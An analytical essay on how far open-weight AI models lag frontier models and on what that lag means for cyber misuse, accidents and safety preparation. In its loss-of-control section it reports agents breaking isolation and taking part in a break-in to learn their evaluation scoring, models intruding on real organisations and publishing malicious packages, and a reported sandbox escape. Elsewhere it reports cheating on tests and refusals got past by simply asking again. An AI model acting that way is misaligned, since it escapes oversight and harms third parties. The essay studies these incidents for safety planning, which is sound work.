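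The lag in general ability has not shrunk in the same way. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, uses approximate values from Epoch's chart to put the gap between US and Chinese models at about 3 points when DeepSeek-R1 came out and about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison of Claude Fable 5 (163) and Kimi K3 (158) gives a gap of 5 points.

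Estimates for single models are much less certain than these averages suggest. Epoch scores Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released the same week as K2.6.

The newest estimates for GLM-5.3 differ. CAISI put it about four months behind the US frontier on cyberattacks, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it six to seven months behind on Epoch's separate index of cyber skills. The use of different tests could easily explain the gap between the two estimates.

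Public benchmarks may also make late-comers look closer to the leading developers than they are. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the four-month gap Epoch reports could be closer to eight months. The private tests may overstate the gap, though, because people often run open models through outside hosts, which sometimes serve a degraded version.

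All of these figures measure the time from one model's release to another's. A closed developer can study its own model for some time before release, so it has longer to learn how the model misbehaves than the published lag suggests.

### Why a lead can buy preparation time

Lennart Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why leaders and followers can both advance while the gap between them persists. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to a given performance, so more developers can afford to reach it (the *access effect*). They also let every developer, including the leader, get more performance from the same budget (the *performance effect*). The largest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and can warn others before those capabilities become common.

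Falling costs alone would give the leader a long head start. Suppose that the cost of a given performance falls threefold each year, and that a follower spends a fraction $1/R$ of what the leader spent. The follower catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln 3}\ \text{years}$$

Epoch estimates, with low confidence in the GPT-5 figure, that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. At that ratio ($R = 11$), the wait would be about 2.2 years, but Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. The estimates are rough, and Moonshot may have trained its model more efficiently. Still, the difference between the two times is large enough to suggest that late-comers gain a lot from earlier developers' work, whether they read about it or copy it.

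*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that controlling who has a capability becomes harder as the number of developers grows, so society should also reduce the harm the capability does once it spreads. The paper distinguishes between avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, and remedying the damage. For cyberattacks, this could mean prosecuting attackers, repairing software, and keeping backups. In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She prefers to use this period to prepare, because trying to stop the spread altogether would require very intrusive controls and would probably fail.

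Their argument can be written as a condition. Let $L$ be the lag, $P$ the time a defender needs to prepare, and $d$ the delay before that defender can start. The defender is exposed if

$$d + P > L$$

and the exposure lasts for $d + P - L$. If the lag is five months, a bank that gets early access to a new model and needs three months to repair its systems is safe with two months to spare. Suppose a hospital needs the same three months but can't start until the open model arrives. Its $d$ equals $L$, so it is exposed for the full three months, however long the lag was.

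Most organisations probably have no access to a model when its developer restricts it to selected partners. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* cites a security researcher who studies frontier models to anticipate attacks and worries that restricted access will leave defenders fewer ways to do so. Restriction keeps the model from attackers, but it helps most defenders only if the selected partners fix software that everyone uses.

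### Checking the argument against Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Several published estimates imply a date, counted from that announcement, by which other developers should have caught up.

| Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|
| AISI's lag for recent open models, 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| AISI's lag for 2025 models, 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
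| US lead over China according to David Sacks, 6 to 9 months | October 2026 to January 2027 |
| Anthropic's expectation for many other companies, 6 to 12 months | October 2026 to April 2027 |

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, 143 days (about 4.7 months) after Anthropic's announcement. Anyone who had planned around the 2025 lag would have been at least five weeks late. Anthropic's lag figure, reported in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, is the only one meant as a forecast. Anthropic was forecasting when many companies would catch up, so a single early arrival doesn't refute it.

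GLM-5.3 did about as well as Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's test, but on Epoch's broader cyber index it only matched the level closed models had reached in early 2026, before Mythos existed. The exploit result may matter more for security, because exploit-building was what had set Mythos apart. After GLM-5.2's release, Drew Dennison, chief technology officer of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building exploits, but two months later GLM-5.3 was.

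It is harder to say whether defenders were ready. Weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert wrote that the model had crossed the Mythos threshold and that little had visibly changed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely keeps to this view but is now "nervous about it". In the meantime there had been a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October", including one in GitLab. Lambert also mentions overworked incident responders and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though he notes that these exchanges have a long history of hacks.

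A rise in disclosures is ambiguous evidence. Each disclosure means that somebody found a flaw and probably told the people who can repair it, which is part of the preparation the lag was supposed to allow. But a public flaw that has not been repaired also helps attackers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) already described a spike in disclosures after Mythos appeared. It is unclear how much of October's trouble came from open models, closed models or neither.

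Epoch's experiment with Firefox shows one way preparation can take too long. Firefox's developers publish code fixes before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. In one case, a user only had to visit a website for an attacker to be able to steal files from their computer. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to lure people to the site, so the exploit is one step in a longer attack.

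The experiment also shows a limit of the condition above. Defenders can use a five-month lead to fix old flaws, but each new fix gives attackers information that they may exploit within days once a capable model is public. From then on, the risk depends mainly on whether an attacker can build an exploit before the company delivers an update. A longer lag before GLM-5.3 would not have helped with flaws introduced after its release.

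### Misuse and the least guarded model

An attacker doesn't need every model to help, only one that is capable enough. If an attack requires capability $c^*$, and model $i$ has capability $c_i$ and safeguards of strength $g_i$, the protection that matters is

$$g_{\text{effective}} = \min_{i\,:\,c_i \ge c^*} g_i$$

One late-comer without safety learning can undo much of what other developers do to prevent misuse. Suppose three models could carry out a certain attack, and getting past their safeguards would cost $15,000, $10,000 and $50. If the first two developers doubled their protection, an attacker who knew about the third model would still need only $50 to get past its safeguards.

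The minimum is taken only over models that reach $c^*$. The strongest closed models have capabilities that no open model has, so protection against attacks that require those capabilities still depends on the earlier developers' safeguards. The lag is how long this remains true for each new capability.

Late-comers may also make the same attack cheaper. At advertised prices, a long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro doesn't get as far, but an attacker can make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude. AISI found that the open models' safeguards did little to hinder its testers. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

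The formula assumes that attackers know which model is weakest and can run it. Many don't know or can't run it, and a person who would misuse a familiar chat service may give up when it refuses. Careful developers therefore still prevent some harm, mostly from less determined people. More organised attackers already seem to be using open tools. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

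### Accidents and the number of developers

With accidents, each developer adds a risk of its own. If $n$ developers each have a yearly chance $p$ of a serious accident, and these accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the formula, because nobody knows the real values.

| Developers | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one accident |
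|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 2% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 2% for three, 5% for seven | 34.3% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |

In the third row, seven late-comers have skipped part of the safety work. Most of the risk then comes from them, but ten developers would together be riskier than three even if all of them were careful. Shared safety methods lower $p$ for everyone who uses them, as in the last row.

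Real accidents are unlikely to be independent. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of an accident from its own mistakes, and there is also a 1% chance that a flaw common to all ten causes every one of them to fail. Each developer's total risk is still about 2%. The chance of at least one accident falls from 18.3% to

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 10.5\%$$

But there is now a 1% chance that all ten developers have an accident at once, which would practically never happen if the accidents were independent. Accidents become rarer, but the worst year becomes much worse. Developers also learn less from accidents, because if all ten fail together, none can use another's accident to prevent its own.

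Developers could share a flaw because they used the same base model, teacher, testing software or training methods. A shared base model may also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. Developers may also end up with the same flaw without copying anything. GLM-5.3's rule-breaking in Irregular's tests may be an example, since *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had also seen closed models draw on memorised code. The cause could be as ordinary as rewarding models for correct answers without checking how they got them.

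Late-comers have the advantage of being able to watch earlier developers. GLM-5.3's successes in Irregular's attack scenarios followed a progression that Irregular had already seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If dangerous behaviour also follows a progression, earlier developers will usually meet each problem first, and a late-comer can know months ahead what to test for.

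### Loss of control and the 2026 agent incidents

A late-comer can skip an earlier developer's work on loss of control only if the earlier developer has solved the problem, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that nobody has. The best-documented one is the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the break-in. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

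At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up wrongly. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Both companies rank near the top of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, so these failures happened at developers that had paid attention to safety.

Late-comers' models are starting to show similar behaviour. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article, links to a report by independent researchers that Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. The Straits Times later wrote that there was no evidence of Chinese agents escaping their operators' control, so the report on Kimi needs confirmation. If it is right, it also shows that containment can't be left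 to developers, because anyone can run an open-weight model as an agent, and everyone who does has to contain it.

A late-comer could copy some of what earlier developers have learned within weeks, including OpenAI's test with decoy targets and better isolation for evaluations. But a developer that knows about an incident can train against that kind of behaviour, so a perfect score on the resulting test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in situations nobody has thought of. Earlier developers don't know how to train an agent that reliably stays within its limits, so a late-comer can't learn this from them.

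The lag still determines whether it can learn the rest in time. Let $S$ be the time an earlier developer needs to understand an incident and publish the details, and $A$ the time a late-comer needs to act on them. The lesson arrives before the late-comer has an equally capable model if

$$S + A < L$$

For the Hugging Face break-in, $S$ was about six weeks, since OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation came out on 26 August. With a lag of four months, that leaves a late-comer two and a half months to adapt its own tests. Anthropic's earliest incidents were in April, so for those $S$ was at least three months, which leaves less than a month.

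### How safety learning could arrive in time

The case for optimism is fairly strong, because several kinds of safety work are getting cheaper just as late-comers need them. Incident reports are perhaps the best example. A report helps other developers only if it comes out within weeks and gives enough detail to rebuild the test. A late-comer's staff then need to run that test before every release, with someone who has the authority to act on the result. Companies have legal and commercial reasons to publish less than this, so regulators could help by passing on the confidential incident reports they receive, with the company's secrets removed.

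Running an evaluation now costs a trivial amount compared with training a model. Ten full attempts on AISI's simulated network with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460. But designing such a network takes experts, and a developer that has the test can train its model to pass it. Government institutes can solve both problems by keeping the tests private and running them for any company that asks. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. That left Moonshot a few days to reconsider, but results that late are unlikely to change a decision. Institutes would need access several weeks earlier, and the developer would have to say in advance which result would make it delay the release.

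Open models also help defenders prepare, particularly those without access to restricted ones. SC Media reports that Semgrep used GLM-5.2 to look for a common flaw in which software fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. With a bare prompt, the model scored 39% on a measure that combines how many flaws it found with how many of its alarms were real. The best result with Claude was 37%. GLM-5.2 still missed many flaws and raised many false alarms, and Dennison says that good software around the model made more difference than the choice of model. But it cost about 17 cents for each flaw it found, roughly an eighth of the price of frontier models, so a small company can afford to use it on its own code without waiting for Anthropic to grant access.

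Henry Papadatos's objection that attackers adapt faster than defenders applies here too, since defenders must also repair the flaws they find and get the repairs to users. Late-comers could help defenders by giving them a model early and keeping the weights private until the repairs have reached users. Z.ai gave defenders early access to GLM-5.3, but it set a two-week delay on releasing the weights instead of tying the release to the repairs.

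In the long run, automated safety research could do the most to change how the time lag affects risk. A model that can do a researcher's work can also write difficult test questions, search for jailbreaks, label training data and look for signs of cheating. A late-comer that catches up in capability would therefore have the labour for much of the safety work it had missed, even without experienced staff. Z.ai, for example, could use the agents that helped train GLM-5.3 for safety work.

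A late-comer that uses its own model for safety research must still choose to do the work. The research takes computing power that could otherwise improve the product, and several late-comers have already chosen the product. The results may also be unreliable if the model has the faults it is supposed to find. A model that reproduces answers from memory against instructions might report that a safeguard works because it has learned what a successful result looks like. Irregular advises operators to monitor a model's reasoning and its obedience to instructions as well as the accuracy of its answers, and a developer would need to do at least that before trusting its model's safety research. Earlier developers could help by publishing the tools and checks they use on automated research, including examples where a model's results misled them.
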